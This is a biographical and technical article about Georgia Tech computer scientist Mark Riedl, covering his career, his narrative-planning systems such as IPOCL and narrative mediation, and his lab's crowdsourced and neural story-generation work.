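# Mark Riedl: career and research, from narrative planning to human-centered AI at Georgia Tech

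## Mark Riedl's posts and present position

Mark Riedl is a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, where he is a professor in the School of Interactive Computing, holds an endowed chair in artificial intelligence and directs the Machine Learning Center. He is known mainly for his work on story generation, in which a program produces the events of a story and often the text that tells them. He has worked on this since his doctorate, along with interactive stories in which a user takes part. He later also began researching how to teach software agents (programs that choose actions in some environment) to behave acceptably, and explainable AI, which studies how to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Georgia Tech, which is not a neutral judge, counts him among the leading researchers in explainable AI in *School of IC Professor Receives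 Endowed Professorship*.

### Degrees and academic posts

Riedl earned his three degrees, all in computer science, at North Carolina State University in Raleigh. His early work was close to human–computer interaction. Robert St. Amant advised his 2001 master's thesis, *A Computational Model of Navigation in Social Environments*, and the two also published together on cognitive modeling, the computer simulation of human perception and thinking. Riedl turned to stories during his Ph.D. under R. Michael Young, and completed his dissertation on balancing plot and character in September 2004. His *Complete C.V.*, which runs to late 2017, lists these dates and those of his next three posts.

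From 2004 to 2007 he was a research scientist at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, where he built training systems around interactive stories. Georgia Tech hired him as an assistant professor in 2007 and promoted him to associate professor in 2014. Neither his own biography nor the university's gives the year he became a full professor. Georgia Tech still called him an associate professor in January 2020, and he was a professor by April 2025 (Snedeker, 2025, *Professor's CNBC Course Highlights College's Leadership in Expanding AI Literacy*).

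| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | B.S., computer science | North Carolina State University |
| 2001 | M.S., computer science | North Carolina State University |
| 2004 | Ph.D., computer science | North Carolina State University |
| 2004–2007 | Research scientist | Institute for Creative Technologies, University of Southern California |
| 2007–2014 | Assistant professor | School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech |
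| From 2014 | Associate professor | School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech |
| Between January 2020 and April 2025 | Promotion to professor | School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech |
| From January 2020 | Associate director | Machine Learning Center at Georgia Tech |
| From 2026 | Director | Machine Learning Center at Georgia Tech |
| From 2026 | Githesh Ramamurthy Professor in AI | College of Computing, Georgia Tech |

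Riedl has worked in the School of Interactive Computing throughout his time in Atlanta. Georgia Tech's *Directory* lists it as one of five schools of computing, alongside those for computer science, computational science and engineering, cybersecurity and privacy, and computing instruction. Its faculty broadly study how computing interacts with people and the physical world, including through robotics, AI and interface design. A researcher could therefore combine AI with storytelling and games there without moving to a humanities department. Snedeker has also reported on other research at the School. Judy Hoffman, an assistant professor, and the doctoral student Sahil Khose assembled more than 33,000 computer-generated aerial images for training drones' vision systems. Another doctoral student, Yuxi Wu, studied how people could protect their privacy by acting collectively.

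### The Machine Learning Center

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following rules that a person wrote out in full. Georgia Tech founded the Machine Learning Center, or ML@GT, in 2016 to bring together people working on it across the university. The center sits in the College of Computing, but its first director, Essa, wrote in *Announcing the new Interdisciplinary Research Center for Machine Learning at Georgia Tech* that it represents the whole institution. According to Georgia Tech's *Welcome to the Machine Learning Center*, it has more than 190 affiliated faculty members and 60 Ph.D. students. Their fields include computer vision, robotics, computational finance and health systems, and federal agencies and industry fund their work. Affiliated faculty keep their posts in their schools, so Riedl belongs to both the center and a school.

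He joined the center's leadership in January 2020 as one of six new associate directors. Georgia Tech's *ML@GT Adds Six New Associate Directors to Leadership Team* (2020) lists their roles. Deven Desai, from the business school, took law, policy and ethics. Yao Xie took data science and George Lan took statistics, both from industrial engineering. Polo Chau handled relations with companies, and Mark Davenport looked after the community of faculty and students. Riedl became associate director for machine learning and artificial intelligence, responsible for coordinating the center's strategy toward the broader field of AI. The distinction between machine learning and AI made sense for someone with his background, because much of AI, including the planning methods on which he built his early career, involves no machine learning.

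Riedl has since succeeded Irfan Essa as director. Georgia Tech does not appear to have published the date of the appointment. Its undated announcement of Riedl's endowed professorship places the change "earlier this year" and says Essa had served ten years as the inaugural director. Counting ten years from the center's founding gives 2026. Riedl held the post by December 1 of that year, when Georgia Tech's *Fascinating* (2026) introduced him as director. An older biography on the center's website, Georgia Tech's *Mark Riedl*, still lists him as associate director.

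### Chairs, awards and funders

Riedl has held two named chairs, which at American universities usually carry money from a donor's gift as well as a title. He held the first, the Taetle Chair, as an associate professor and kept it after his promotion. He probably received it after 2017, since his vita from that year does not list it among his honors. In 2026 Vivek Sarkar, dean of the College of Computing, appointed him the first Githesh Ramamurthy Professor in AI.

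The donor, Githesh Ramamurthy, earned a master's degree at Georgia Tech in 1983 and is chairman and chief executive of CCC Intelligent Solutions, whose software helps insurers and repair shops settle car insurance claims. In Georgia Tech's *Force Multipliers*, Ramamurthy says he made the gift because he believes AI will speed up work across many disciplines. Riedl's lab website and a Georgia Tech profile have spelled his first name "Gitesh", but the correct spelling is "Githesh", as given in his company biography, *Githesh Ramamurthy*.

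Riedl told Georgia Tech that the endowment would pay for research "that might otherwise not have been funded", and that he would put it toward explainable AI for everyday users. But in his current biography, *Mark Riedl*, he warns prospective students that he cannot support a graduate research assistantship at this time, though he is still looking for people who want to do "high-risk, high-reward research" outside the mainstream.

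Early in his independent career, Riedl received two awards that were more grants for research than prizes for past work. The first, in 2011, was a Young Faculty Award from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for funding speculative research. By his account, the award program accepted 9% of applicants. The second, in 2013, was a CAREER Award, the main grant for junior faculty from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The College of Computing also named him its outstanding junior faculty member for 2012, and Google gave him a faculty award in 2013.

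He also helped organize academic meetings in his field. In 2007 he founded and co-chaired a symposium on narrative technologies under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and in 2010 he was general co-chair of an international conference on interactive digital storytelling. He chaired the program committee of AAAI's conference on AI and interactive digital entertainment in 2011 and the conference itself in 2012. That conference gave its first test-of-time award to Riedl and Young in November 2025, as Georgia Tech reported in *Professor Earns Test-of-Time Award at AI and Computer Gaming Conference* (2025).

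Riedl's funders include the NSF, DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the U.S. Army and the Department of Health and Human Services, as well as Disney, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to *Mark Riedl, human-centered artificial intelligence expert* (Isles, 2023). A system that adapts a story to what its user does can serve both an officer in training and a theme park visitor, and Riedl has consulted for both markets. In 2010 and 2011 he advised Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's parks, on AI for managing stories. He also worked with two contractors, Intelligent Systems Technology and Aptima, on training technology.

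### From entertainment to human-centered AI

Riedl's research group was called the Entertainment Intelligence Lab for most of its existence. It is now the Human-Centered AI Lab, and its website still includes the old name in parentheses. The date of the change is unclear, and Georgia Tech was still using the two names together in 2026.

The new name reflects a real change in emphasis. In his vita of 2017, Riedl's main research question was how computers can "autonomously create engaging experiences for users of virtual worlds and computer games". In Riedl's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Lab*, the aim is to research intelligent systems that can "understand and enhance the human condition". That is broad enough to cover almost anything, and the list of research areas beneath it is more informative:

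- Computational narrative takes in story generation, the understanding of stories by programs, and agents that hold a conversation.
- Responsible AI covers explainable AI, ways to reduce the harm that algorithms do, and value alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values.
- Work on agents uses text adventures, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands, and open-ended role-playing games. It also examines how an agent can adapt when something unfamiliar turns up in its environment.
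- Computational creativity includes programs that generate game levels and other game content, and tools that support human creators.

Riedl's lab therefore still works on stories and games, alongside questions about how AI systems affect the people who use them. Two other interests seem recent. His biography now mentions mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs internally, but the profile by Isles does not. His Georgia Tech faculty profile, *Mark Riedl*, adds legal questions, including copyright in AI output and liability for what agents do.

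### Planners, language models and reinforcement learning

Riedl first built story systems with planners and later used language models. His work on agents relies heavily on reinforcement learning. These techniques differ in what a person must supply and what the program can guarantee.

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Someone must first describe each available action by its preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and its effects (what becomes true afterward). Suppose the goal is for a thief to have the jewels from a locked safe. Taking the jewels achieves this, but the safe must be open first. A planner that works backward from the goal therefore adds the action of opening the safe, which requires a key. If a guard has the key at the start, the planner can add an action in which the thief steals it.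 The search ends when every precondition either holds at the start or results from an earlier action, and no other action in the plan undoes it. This ensures that the plan makes causal sense. The drawback is that preparing a planner is laborious, because a person must write down everything it uses about safes, guards and keys.

A language model avoids most of that labor. It is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. In training, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could continue a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages. To write, the program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and predicts again. Given the opening of a story about a robbery, it can bring in alarms and getaway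 cars that nobody defined for it. But prediction alone does not explicitly check preconditions, so the thief may open the safe without having the key. Large recent models make such mistakes far less often than the small ones researchers started with. The familiar chatbots are large language models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Reinforcement learning, which concerns action more than text, trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, a programmer might award ten points for each pellet the agent eats and deduct five hundred when a ghost catches it. After each move, the agent uses the reward it receives to update its estimate of how many points that kind of move brings in the long run. At first it moves more or less at random. Over many games it comes to favor the moves with the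 highest estimates, including some that lose points now and gain more later. The programmer never has to spell out a strategy but does have to get the reward right, because anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the training, and this is the source of much of the difficulty of value alignment.

### Teaching

In 2010, Riedl and his colleague Andrea Thomaz replaced all the projects in Georgia Tech's introductory AI course with Pac-Man exercises in Python. According to his own list, Riedl taught the course seven times between 2009 and 2016.

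His other courses stayed closer to his research. He taught game AI about as often as the introductory course, in a standard and an advanced version. In 2012 he redesigned the standard version to stress critical thinking and design over implementation details. Faculty at Northeastern University adopted his assignments. A third course, on storytelling in virtual worlds, combined computer science with psychology and narratology (the study of how narratives work) and drew students from outside computing. He has also taught in Georgia Tech's online master's program in computer science. Georgia Tech now lists his subjects as the foundations of AI, machine learning and natural language processing, along with AI for games.

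In 2025 CNBC Make It, the American broadcaster's section on careers and money, released an online course, *How to Use AI to Be More Successful at Work*, with Riedl as one of its teachers. According to Snedeker, the course lasts 90 minutes, costs less than $100 and comes with a workbook for finding places in one's job and daily life where AI could help. Its intended audience includes job seekers, small-business owners with too much administrative work, and employees who have never used AI tools. Riedl taught the parts on the foundations of AI, and one of the longest sections dealt with large language models. He said that when these models arrived as chatbots, anyone could for the first time interact naturally with an AI system without learning to program.

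## Planning stories and making them interactive, 1999–2007

Riedl moved from human–computer interaction to stories when he joined the Liquid Narrative Group at North Carolina State. His doctoral advisor, R. Michael Young, ran the group and became a regular co-author. Most storytelling software at the time followed a script that a designer had fixed in advance, so it could not adjust to its user's interests or abilities. In his dissertation, *Narrative Planning* (2004), Riedl had a planner make up the story instead. He wanted the story to have both plot coherence and character believability. Plot coherence means that the audience can see how the main events bear on the outcome. Character believability means that the characters' actions seem to come from their own beliefs, desires and traits. An ordinary planner helps greatly with plot coherence but does nothing to make the characters believable.

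### Characters without reasons

The journal paper *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) illustrates the problem with an example about a king, a knight and a princess who live in a castle with a tower. The story's author asks for an ending in which the king is dead and the princess is locked in the tower. A planner can reach this ending in two steps by having the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. Every precondition holds, but a reader cannot tell why she did either thing. Although the king presumably does not want to die, the planner treats the characters as a team working toward the author's ending.

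An author could forbid princesses from killing kings, but that would also rule out a story in which a princess kills a king in self-defense. Scoring plans by believability helps only somewhat, because a planner stops at the first plan that reaches the ending and may find a short, senseless plan before a longer, sensible one. Riedl and Young therefore changed the definition of a finished plan.

Earlier story generators tended to achieve one property at the expense of the other. James Meehan's Tale-Spin, from 1976, worked out what each character would do from moment to moment. Its characters had reasons for acting, but nothing steered the story as a whole, and some stories were very short or oddly structured. Michael Lebowitz's Universe, from the 1980s, planned soap-opera episodes toward an author's goal without separating the author's goals from the characters'. Riedl and Young kept the central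 planner and tried to make its characters appear to act for themselves.

### Causal links and frames of commitment

They started from a family of programs called partial-order causal-link planners. Such a planner tracks the steps in the story so far, the characters and objects involved in them, which steps must come before others, and the causal links between them. A causal link records that one step creates a condition that a later step needs. If Aladdin takes a magic lamp and later gives it to the king, a link connects the taking to the giving, labeled with the condition that Aladdin has the lamp. Steps that do not affect each other can stay unordered.

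As in the example of the safe, the planner works backward from the ending by repairing flaws. One flaw is an open condition, a precondition that nothing in the plan brings about yet. The planner repairs it by drawing a causal link from the starting situation, an existing step or a new step. Another flaw is a causal threat, which arises when another step could undo a condition that a link still depends on. If the genie must be alive to cast a spell, for example, a step that kills the genie cannot come just before the spell. The planner moves the killing before the link starts or after it ends. When no repair works, the planner backs up and tries a different branch of the search.

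Riedl and Young's planner, IPOCL (Intent-based Partial Order Causal Link), adds frames of commitment. Each frame specifies a character, a goal, the actions the character takes to pursue it, and the final action that achieves it. A motivating step must give the character the goal before any action in the frame. The person who describes the story world marks events that can motivate a character by including the resulting intention among their effects. For example, when a king orders a loyal knight to fetch something, one effect is that the knight intends the king to have it. A plan is complete only when every precondition holds, no threats remain, and every action belongs to at least one frame, except for what Riedl and Young call happenings, such as accidents, which nobody has to intend.

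The planner consequently has three more kinds of flaw to deal with:

- An open motivation flaw means that a character has a goal which nothing in the story has prompted. The planner looks for an event that could have prompted it, or adds one.
- An intent flaw marks an action that may belong to an existing frame, typically because it makes possible something the same character does later in that frame. The planner can include the action or leave it out.
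- An intentional threat means that one character has two goals that contradict each other. The planner arranges for the character to finish with one before taking up the other.

IPOCL does not require a list of the characters' goals in advance. It plans backward from the ending, so any action it adds could be the last step of a character's plan that it has not yet identified. It picks one of the action's effects, treats that effect as the character's goal, and opens a frame. This goal can differ from the author's. In Riedl and Young's bribery example, the author wants the President to end up corrupt, while the villain offers the money to gain control over him.

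### The Aladdin example

For their main example, Riedl and Young gave IPOCL and a conventional causal-link planner the same story world, loosely based on *Aladdin*. Jafar is a king, Aladdin is a knight loyal to him, and a dragon in the mountains has a lamp with a genie inside. In the required ending, Jafar and Jasmine are married and the genie is dead.

Both planners found that Jafar could win Jasmine through a love spell, that the genie could cast it once Jafar had the lamp, and that Aladdin could bring him the lamp. In the conventional planner's story, Aladdin travels to the mountains, kills the dragon, takes the lamp and hands it to Jafar, but he has no reason to do any of this.

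When IPOCL added the step in which Aladdin hands over the lamp, it chose one of that step's effects, that Jafar has the lamp, as Aladdin's goal. This created a frame of commitment with a motivation flaw, because nothing had yet given Aladdin that goal. The planner repaired the flaw by adding an earlier step in which Jafar orders Aladdin, who is his loyal knight from the start of the story, to get the lamp. IPOCL later assigned the rest of Aladdin's quest to the same frame, because each action made a later one possible. It also placed the order in Jafar's frame, whose goal was to marry Jasmine, so Jafar sends Aladdin for the lamp because he is in love with her.

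IPOCL supplied reasons for two other actions in a similar way. In the conventional story, the genie casts the love spell unprompted, and Aladdin later kills the genie for no stated reason. In IPOCL's version, Jafar uses the lamp to command the spell, and the genie's frightening appearance, a happening, makes Aladdin want it dead. Aladdin's motive is thin, but readers can identify it.

### Fabulist and its evaluation

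The dissertation also added to planning a model of personality that steered characters toward consistent behavior but let them act out of character when the story required it. Another addition let the planner settle details of the starting situation during the search, much as a writer might decide halfway through a draft that a character had owned a gun all along.

These methods went into a system called Fabulist, for which the Liquid Narrative Group lists Riedl as lead developer. The story planner first produces the events in the order they occur. A discourse planner then determines how to tell them, and a final component renders the telling in some medium. For the Aladdin stories, that component produced plain English text from sentence templates.

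Riedl and Young used the two Aladdin texts to test whether IPOCL helped readers understand the characters. They used a question-answering method from their earlier paper *An Objective Character Believability Evaluation Procedure for Multi-Agent Story Generation Systems* (2005) rather than asking for opinions about believability. Thirty-two computer science undergraduates in a game design course each read one of the texts for extra credit. They then rated possible answers to "why" questions on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). One possible answer to why Aladdin slew the dragon, for example, was that Jafar had ordered him to get the lamp. There were 82 question-answer pairs for the IPOCL story and 52 for the shorter conventional one.

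QUEST, a psychological model that predicts how readers answer questions about a story, separately classified the answers as good or poor. The model assumes that a story contains the information a reader needs to explain what the characters do. Riedl and Young therefore expected readers to agree with its predictions more closely when the story gave the characters' motives.

| Mean reader rating (1 to 4) | IPOCL story | Conventional story | One-tailed test |
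|---|---|---|---|
| Answers QUEST predicted to be good | 3.20 | 2.99 | p < 0.0585 |
| Answers QUEST predicted to be poor | 1.19 | 1.30 | p < 0.05 |

Both differences went in the expected direction, but they are small, and only the one for poor answers met the usual 5% threshold. Riedl and Young call the evidence strong, which seems generous for a comparison of one story from each planner. They acknowledge that they did not control for length and that the IPOCL text included explicit statements of intention, such as "Aladdin wants King Jafar to have the magic lamp". They expected the same result without these sentences, because people are good at inferring intentions. But stating a motive in the text makes questions about it easier, whichever planner produced the plot, so the study cannot separate the effect of these sentences from the benefit of a better-motivated plot.

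The IPOCL story also took a lot of computation to produce. The search generated 1,857,373 partial plans and took about 12.3 hours on a 3 GHz computer, including 11.6 hours spent reclaiming memory. Guessing at characters' motives multiplies the planner's options. Suppose an action can take place with *b* different combinations of characters, objects and places, and that it has *e* effects and *a* characters who perform it intentionally. Each of those characters may be acting for any one of the effects or for none of them, so the planner can have up to *b*(*e* + 1)<sup>*a*</sup> options when it adds the action. The wedding could happen in two places, had six effects and involved two intentional actors, so there were 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 options at the first step of the search.

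The program finished only because Riedl and Young listed which goals suited which characters and heavily penalized any others. With a general-purpose scoring rule alone, it ran out of memory. They also had to write out 37 facts about the starting situation and 11 types of action to produce a story of 13 events.

IPOCL's characters also cannot fail, a limit that matters more for the stories themselves. Every frame ends with an action that achieves the goal, so a hero can defeat a villain only after the villain has got what he wanted. Riedl and Young acknowledge that failure is a natural part of most stories and especially important in comedy and tragedy. They also note that effects such as suspense may require a program to plan the events and the telling together, which Fabulist does not do.

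### Narrative mediation

A plan of this kind plays out the same way every time. Interactive stories usually vary by using a story graph, as in a choose-your-own-adventure book, where each fixed scene leads to a choice of next scene. Someone has to write all the scenes in advance, so these graphs usually offer few choices. In *From Linear Story Generation to Branching Story Graphs* (2005), Riedl and Young examined an alternative called narrative mediation, which they had been developing with colleagues since at least 2003.

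The system first plans the best single story it can, including the user's expected actions. It then examines the causal links in that story to find every point where the user could break it. Riedl and Young call a user's action an exception if it would undo a condition that an earlier step has established and a later step still needs. The system prepares a response to each possible exception. It can accommodate the action by planning a new story from that point on, or intervene by secretly replacing the action with a similar one that leaves the original story intact. If the user shoots at an important character, for example, the shot might miss or the gun might jam.

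Suppose a user in the Aladdin world plays Jasmine and leaves for the mountains just before the wedding. The bride and groom have to be in the same place, so her departure is an exception. Jafar can travel too, and the wedding can happen in either location, so the system could accommodate her by sending him after her. Now suppose the user plays Aladdin and attacks the genie as soon as Jafar summons it. The love spell needs a living genie, and nothing else in that world can make Jasmine love Jafar. If the genie died, no new plan would reach the ending, so the system would have to intervene and make Aladdin's sword miss.

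Every replacement story has its own causal links and therefore its own exceptions. The system repeats the analysis before the user begins, building a tree of complete stories, and uses interventions to keep the tree from growing forever. During play, it only has to look up the right branch.

The paper's main claim is that narrative mediation can express any interactive story that a story graph without loops can. Riedl and Young sketch a proof by describing a procedure that converts such a graph into linked plans. It first copies any scene that several paths share, which turns the graph into a tree. It then takes one of the user's choices and joins the scene before it, the choice and the scene after it into a single plan. The other choices at that point become exceptions that lead to other plans. The procedure repeats this until it has handled every choice.

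Unlike standard story graphs, mediation trees can also represent the user and the other characters acting at the same time instead of taking turns. The trees cannot represent loops that would let a user return to the same scene indefinitely.

This result meant that any planner able to record causal links and replan could, in principle, produce branching stories. It did not guarantee that the planner would find a good story for each branch, or find one quickly. IPOCL took 12 hours to find a single story, which suggests that speed could be a serious problem.

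This paper won Riedl and Young their test-of-time award in 2025. Riedl told Georgia Tech that the paper was still relevant because it had tried to provide a framework for "a grand challenge in AI" as well as presenting a technology. He said game designers still struggle to balance a coherent story against the user's control over it.

### Training simulations at the Institute for Creative Technologies

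By the time the 2005 paper appeared, Riedl was at the Institute for Creative Technologies, where he applied narrative mediation to military training. He worked with Andrew Stern of Procedural Arts, who had created the interactive drama *Façade* with Michael Mateas. *Believable Agents and Intelligent Story Adaptation for Interactive Storytelling* (2006) describes Riedl and Stern's prototype, the Interactive Narrative Tacit Adaptive Leader Experience (IN-TALE).

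The trainee plays a U.S. Army captain responsible for security at a market during a peacekeeping mission abroad. A merchant named Saleh accuses his rival Hassan of luring away customers, complains to the captain about the troops and predicts violence. Hassan is friendly throughout but plants a bomb at Saleh's place of business. The bomb is a dud but still causes panic in the market.

A program called the Automated Story Director holds the plan for this scenario and directs the characters when the plot requires it. Otherwise they act on their own, using software first developed for *Façade*. They open their shops, run errands and respond when the captain talks to them. Few of these exchanges affect a causal link, so the trainee can do a great deal without disrupting the plot.

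Arresting Hassan early does disturb it, because he has to be free to plant the bomb. The Director prepares for such cases in stages. It first tries to restore the condition that the trainee has undone. If that fails, it plans replacements for the events that depended on it. As a last resort, it chooses new goals and learning situations and rebuilds the scenario. Adapting the story makes more sense here than intervening, since a captain who correctly identifies the bomber should not see the arrest mysteriously fail.

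With Don Dini of the institute and Jason Alderman of Georgia Tech, the two also used the Director in an interactive version of *Little Red Riding Hood*. In *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training*, Riedl, Stern and colleagues (2008) introduced the term "experience manager" for such a program, because it could serve teaching as well as drama. They did not consider IN-TALE an intelligent tutoring system, because it was a place to practice and gave no hints or feedback. They offered the two prototypes as demonstrations, and their outline of the paper mentions no study of users. The prototypes show that one framework could support both a fairy tale and an Army exercise, but not whether officers learned better judgment from it.

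### What later planners kept and changed

*The Story So Far on Narrative Planning* (2024), by Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues, surveyed the field two decades after Riedl's dissertation. Some of its authors were close to that work, including Young himself and Arnav Jhala, who had published with both Young and Riedl in 2004. According to the survey, narrative planners are now largely built on the assumption that characters act on intentions, the concern that led Riedl and Young to build IPOCL. Several planners also retain IPOCL's distinction between intended actions and happenings, and causal coherence remains a common requirement.

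The clearest change is that characters in several newer planners can form false beliefs, act on them and fail. IPOCL could not represent such beliefs. SABRE can use them to create irony and HEADSPACE to build tension, while IMPRACTICAL can generate stories in which characters deceive one another. The survey's running example comes from a comic-book version of *The Empire Strikes Back*, in which Han Solo hides his ship in what he thinks is a cave but is really the belly of a giant worm. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues say HEADSPACE could generate a story like this.

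Researchers have not agreed on which qualities of a story matter most, or on a standard way to specify a story-planning problem. A planner still needs a formal description of its story world. At Georgia Tech, Riedl and his students later tried to learn that kind of knowledge from people and text instead of writing it all by hand.

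## The Georgia Tech lab and its students

Riedl's lab at Georgia Tech tried two main ways of learning story knowledge from existing stories. By 2013 the lab had Scheherazade, a system that used a few dozen short accounts by paid online workers to learn how a familiar situation unfolds. By 2017 the lab was training neural networks on tens of thousands of film plots. Large language models have since overtaken both approaches.

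### Learning a plot graph from a crowd

Boyang Li, Riedl's doctoral student from 2009 to 2014, built Scheherazade with Stephen Lee-Urban, a postdoctoral fellow. The two published it with Riedl and an undergraduate, George Johnston, in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013). Li's dissertation, *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence* (2015), describes the system in more detail.

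Scheherazade represents a situation as a plot graph, a map of the events that can occur, which of them must come before others, and which exclude each other. Li's main example is a bank robbery, for which he collected 60 accounts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers read a short description of a situation and wrote a story of 10 to 20 sentences about it. To make the text easier for a program to process, Li asked for one activity per sentence, simple language in the past tense, and names instead of pronouns. He paid $0.60 to $1 per story, so a graph of 40 to 50 events cost roughly $36 to $80.

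The accounts differ a good deal. In one, John pulls a gun on Sally, the teller, and the police take him away before he gets any money. In another, he hands her a note, shows her the gun and leaves with a full bag. Some writers also skip steps that others include, and different writers use different words for the same step.

The program therefore begins by grouping sentences that seem to describe the same event. It parses each sentence into grammatical relations, such as the one between "handed" and its object "note", and compares relations of the same type, using a dictionary database to measure how close their words are in meaning. Relations near the main verb count for more: if two relations lie *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> steps down from the main words of their sentences, their similarity has a weight of *e*<sup>−0.2(*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> − 2)</sup>. The weight is 1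 when both are at the top and about 0.67 when both are one step lower. The program also compares the sentences' positions in their stories, since waiting in line for movie tickets and waiting in line for popcorn are described in almost the same words.

A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups of similar sentences and discards the rest as noise. This is hard with so little text. About 23% of the robbery sentences belonged to none of the 44 events Li had identified by hand. In the program's groups, 72% of sentences matched the main event of their group, a measure called purity.

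Next, the program works out the order of events. For each pair, it counts the stories that mention both events and how many of those put event A before event B. Its confidence that A comes first is roughly the probability that a fair coin, tossed once per story, would come up heads fewer times than A came first. If 8 of 10 stories put A first, the confidence is about 94%. If 6 do, it is about 62%. For the robbery, Li set the threshold at 75%, so the program would accept the order in the first case and initially leave the events unordered in the second. It can later restore a rejected link if the graph places two events much closer together than the writers usually did. The program matched human judges in roughly 90% of the cases where they agreed unanimously on the order of two events.

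Finally, the program identifies alternatives that do not belong in the same story, such as escaping and being caught, and events that a story can leave out.

### From the graph to a story

Scheherazade generates a story by picking one permitted event at a time. An event is permitted once every event that must precede it has happened, not counting events that are optional or that an exclusion has removed from the graph. Choosing an event removes every event it excludes and any later event that has lost all its predecessors.

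In a simplified robbery graph, John approaches Sally and then either pulls out a gun or hands her a note. If the program picks the gun, it removes the note and the event in which Sally reads it. Sally can still collect the money, because the gun also leads to that event. After John leaves the bank, the program picks whether he drives away or the police arrest him, and the story ends. In one story from the full graph, John waits in line, Sally greets him, he points a gun at her and she screams. She fills a bag with money, he takes it, she presses the alarm, and the police arrest him. The full graph allows more than a million such sequences.

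These stories are usually longer than human ones because the graph merges steps from everyone's accounts. Li shortened them by adapting PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to estimate how typical each event is. The program could then keep the most typical events, which make the situation clear, and add a few of the least typical for interest. In the robbery story, John entering the bank is a typical event and Sally crying is an unusual one.

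### How good were the stories?

Li measured the coherence of robbery stories by how much people felt they had to change them. He paid 450 workers to add, delete or move events until the stories made sense. They edited the 60 original human stories, 100 stories chosen at random from those the graph allowed, and 30 that used the learned events but ignored the graph's structure. Each story contained an obviously wrong event, and Li rejected the work of anyone who didn't delete it.

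| Average per story | Human stories | Scheherazade | Random events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 12.78 | 23.14 | 23.00 |
| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |

*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* calls the system's stories "comparable in quality to simple stories authored by untrained humans". Li's figures support this for the choice of events. Two dull steps, waiting in line and opening the door, accounted for 64.5% of the deletions from Scheherazade's stories, and without them the gap with the human stories disappears. But the editors moved about five times as many events in Scheherazade's stories as in the human ones, even after adjusting for length. Some of these moves may have been a matter of taste, since about a third produced an order that the graph also allowed. Even so, the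 system was clearly worse than people at ordering events. The test covered only one situation.

A plot graph also contains less information than a plan. It can place showing the gun before collecting the money, but it can't record that one causes the other, because Li considered causal relations too hard to extract automatically. Unlike an IPOCL plan, it doesn't record why a character acts. It also can't represent an event that happens twice.

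The lab later made the graphs interactive. Matthew Guzdial, another of Riedl's doctoral students, worked on the playable version. Riedl told Georgia Tech that a player could "perform different actions and still receive a coherent story experience". Each new topic still required a new set of stories, and someone had to choose the topic and name the characters in advance.

### Predicting the next event

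Lara Martin, who began her doctorate with Riedl in 2015, worked on a more ambitious version of the problem, building a program that could tell a story about any topic. In *Event Representations for Automated Story Generation with Deep Neural Nets* (2017), Martin, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues used 42,170 film plots from Wikipedia as training data. Ammanabrolu had joined the lab that year as an undergraduate.

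Their neural networks had to learn what tends to happen next in a story, but almost every sentence in a film summary is unique. In one summary, an old ranch hand travels from Patagonia to Buenos Aires to tell his granddaughter that her mother has died. That event appears only once in the corpus, so a program cannot learn from it what usually follows. Networks that worked word by word could write grammatically but tended to lose the story after about two sentences.

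Martin and colleagues therefore reduced each sentence to one or more events with four slots, for a subject, a verb, an object and one further detail. "John and Mary went to the store" becomes two events, one for John going to the store and one for Mary, each with an empty fourth slot. The program then generalizes the events by replacing people's names with numbered placeholders, most other nouns with broader categories, and verbs with classes of similar verbs. A car, for example, becomes a self-propelled vehicle. As a result, stories about different people and places share many of the same events.

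One network, event2event, predicts the next event from the one before it. This recurrent encoder–decoder reads an event's four slots in order, compresses them into a set of numbers, and uses those numbers to produce a new event one slot at a time. A second network, event2sentence, trained on pairs of events and sentences, turns an event back into text. Its output had placeholders and categories where names and nouns should go, and the researchers left filling them in to later work.

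In one example, the input was "John unwittingly unleashes an insidious pox that rapidly spreads across the Caribbean". The program reduced this to a person, a verb class for taking things apart, and a contagious disease. The networks then generated a sentence in which a male "crumples and is about to be" something in the category of sheaths.

The main measure was perplexity, which is meant to show how hard a text is to predict; lower scores are better. Whole sentences scored 705. Cutting them to four words raised the score to 749, but replacing characters' names lowered it to 167, and generalizing the other words lowered it to 54. The best version used all the events in one sentence to predict all those in the next, and scored 45.

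These numbers probably overstate the progress. The formula in the paper depends only on how often each word or category occurs, so a smaller vocabulary lowers the score even if the network has learned nothing about stories. The researchers also used BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches the actual continuation on a scale from 0 to 1. Events that kept their original words scored 0.19, and the version with the best perplexity scored 0.11. Martin and colleagues considered BLEU a poor fit for this task, reasonably, because a story can continue well in many ways. They did not measure coherence, which they said was difficult to measure.

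The stories were likely to drift for several reasons. The networks predicted from only one or two earlier steps, and they chose a likely next event without looking ahead to an ending. The abstraction that made prediction easier also removed much of the meaning. "His uncle however regards him with disgust" became an event with a relative, a verb of characterizing, a male and a feeling. As the researchers point out, the same event could have come from "Her brother praised the boy for his empathy."

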